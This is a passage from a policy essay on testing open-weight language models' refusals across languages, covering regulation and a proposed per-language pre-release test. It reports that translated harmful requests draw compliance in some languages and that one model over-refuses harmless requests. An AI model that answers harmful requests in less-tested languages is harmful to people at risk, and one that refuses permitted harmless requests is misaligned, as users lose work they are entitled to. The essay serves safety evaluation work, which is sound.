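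Google also acknowledged in its Gemma 3 model card (2025) that the safety evaluations used only English prompts, although it advertised the model as supporting more than 140 languages. English-only tests can miss failures such as the increased compliance in Portuguese that Hawkins and colleagues later found in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model.

Meta had already shown that developers can report refusals by language. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares unsafe answers and false refusals in English and seven other languages, including Hindi and Thai. Meta's researchers reported that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and that they needed good safety data for each one. Outside researchers reached similar conclusions over the next two years.

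Meta also named those eight as the supported languages of Llama 3.1 and discouraged developers from using others without further training and safeguards. Much of the evidence against Llama, including the results in Somali, Yoruba, Bengali and Japanese, concerns languages outside that list. This is a reasonable defence for Meta, but it does little to help a Somali speaker, because the model will still accept questions in Somali and app developers don't have to read the warning.

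More recently, some Chinese developers have left time for testing between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The government institutes released their assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline.

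Those delays were about cyberattacks, but two weeks is enough time to run the automatic part of a multilingual test and have native speakers check a sample, if the requests are ready beforehand. It is not enough time to examine everything.

### What the law requires in December 2026

European and American laws place some duties on developers of powerful open-weight models, but none of the main laws explicitly requires developers to test refusals in several languages.

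The European Union's AI Act distinguishes ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Below that level, a developer that releases a model under a free and open licence must publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright, but is exempt from most of the documentation duties. Above it, even the developer of an open model must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

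The Act requires these evaluations to reflect the state of the art. That requirement doesn't mention languages, but a regulator could reasonably argue that English-only testing no longer meets it for a model sold in a market with 24 official languages.

Many of the models with the clearest language gaps are too small for the question to arise. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

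For a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of Olmo-3.1-32B, and six trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the European threshold. A team that adapts such a model to Danish is even less likely to have duties under the Act, because the Commission's guidelines treat the team as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

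California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that lists, among other things, the languages the model supports. This comes closest to a language rule, but the developer doesn't have to report how safe the model is in any of those languages.

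California's law mainly concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Self-harm advice in Bengali is well outside that definition. The definition also excludes information that the public could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This exclusion is a kind of marginal-risk test, and a developer can't pass it just by showing that someone else's model would give the same answer.

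New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Like California's, they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. These frameworks give developers considerable freedom over what to test, so a company could include rare languages or leave them out.

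Federal law could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What release would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meeting government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
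| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The House sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, but doesn't mention open weights or languages. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

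The timing of government action matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because only a check before release can cover every copy. An emergency order could make a company shut down a hosted service within hours. For open weights, it could stop further downloads from the developer's website, but it would have no practical effect on copies that people already hold around the world. The same limit applies to the emergency shutdowns in California's new proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

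The Great American AI Act, another federal draft, defines "frontier developers" as those with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A university or small nonprofit could fall outside that definition, however capable its model. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not yet cover open models.

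Politicians who worry about safety also want American open models to succeed. The Star reported on legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A fair comparison of those risks would run the same tests on both countries' models. In the MSafeTemp results, the Chinese Qwen3.5-27B complied with far fewer translated harmful requests than the American Olmo-3.1-32B.

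### A test before release

The evidence supports two separate tests, one of what an expert could do with the weights and one of what ordinary users will encounter, because a single safety score would conflate the two.

To decide whether to publish the weights, the developer would follow OpenAI's approach of assuming that the refusals are gone, measuring the model's most dangerous abilities, and comparing them with what is already available. The comparison should include a fixed set of tools from a year or more earlier, so that a series of small increases in danger doesn't go unnoticed. The tests should use whichever language the model handles best, since an attacker would use it too. If the added danger is too great, good refusals in 60 languages would not justify releasing the model.

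To decide whether the model is ready for its users, the developer would then test the unmodified version by language. A reasonable design for each language is as follows:

- Native speakers write or check 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless twins, each in three wordings. Where people commonly write the language in Latin letters as well as its own script, the wordings include both.
- The model answers every wording, and a judge sorts the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and unclear answers.
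- Native speakers label 300 of the answers in the original language, with extra examples of apparent compliance.
- The developer publishes harmful compliance, refusals of the twins and the share of twins answered well, separately for each language.

The languages should include every one that the developer advertises, plus any other in which the model answers most of the harmless twins well. Without that second condition, a company could avoid a bad result in Swahili by removing Swahili from its list. If the model can't answer the twins in a language, the developer should report that the model's safety in that language is unknown. A smaller set written in look-alike letters, with harmless twins written the same way, would show whether altered text defeats the refusals or makes the model refuse everything.

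As a starting point, a model might pass in a language if it complies with no more than 5% of the harmful requests and refuses no more than 10% of the twins. These limits are a judgement, but results from existing models suggest they are attainable. On the HarmBench requests in MSafeTemp, Qwen3.5-27B stayed well under the compliance limit in every language and under the refusal limit on average. GPT-OSS-20B would fail for over-refusal, Gemma-4-31B for compliance in Basque, and Olmo-3.1-32B for compliance in Greek and Albanian.

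FAR.AI used a similar principle for its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes only defences that other developers already use. A rule based on what competitors have achieved is harder to dismiss as impossible, and regulators could tighten it as models improve.

Two hundred requests are enough to catch a serious failure. If each request counts once, a model whose true compliance rate is 10% would have about a 1% chance of staying within the 5% limit. But a model with a true rate of 3% would fail about 4% of the time, so testing it in 40 languages would produce one or two failures by chance. The developer should retest each language in which the model fails, using new requests, before drawing a conclusion.

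Most of the expense is human labour. Suppose the developer tests 40 languages and hires two speakers of each language, each paid $40 an hour. Checking 1,200 prompts at one minute each takes 20 hours, and labelling 300 answers at two minutes each takes another 10.

| | First release | Later release with the same requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per language, two speakers | 60 | 20 |
| Labour cost per language | $2,400 | $800 |
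| Labour cost for 40 languages | $96,000 | $32,000 |

Generating the 48,000 answers would cost little by comparison. At 700 tokens each, they come to about 34 million tokens, or under $70 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Each speaker would work for 30 hours, so the test could fit into a delay like Z.ai's two weeks if the developer had recruited people in advance. A large company could easily afford the test, but a university that couldn't might begin with five or ten languages or share a set of requests with other developers.

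Requests that are shared publicly may end up in the next model's training data, so a trusted outside group could keep part of the set private. The people who read hundreds of violent or abusive answers also need support, and in small language communities the same few people may have to do this work repeatedly.

When a model fails, the developer should usually delay releasing the weights and repair the model with further training, even if that somewhat reduces its general ability. The developer would then have to repeat the ability tests and rerun the language tests with new requests. If the gap remains in a language few people would use to attack anyone, publishing the weights with a plain warning may still be better than keeping them from the researchers most likely to fix it.

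A company that hosts the model should run the language test again on its finished service, with its own guard model and system prompt. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compares the developer's copy, which has a filter, with another host's copy, which does not. Only the developer's copy reasoned before answering, so any difference between them could come from the reasoning instead of the filter. To find out whether its filter works in Hausa, a host should run the test with the filter on and off and keep everything else the same.
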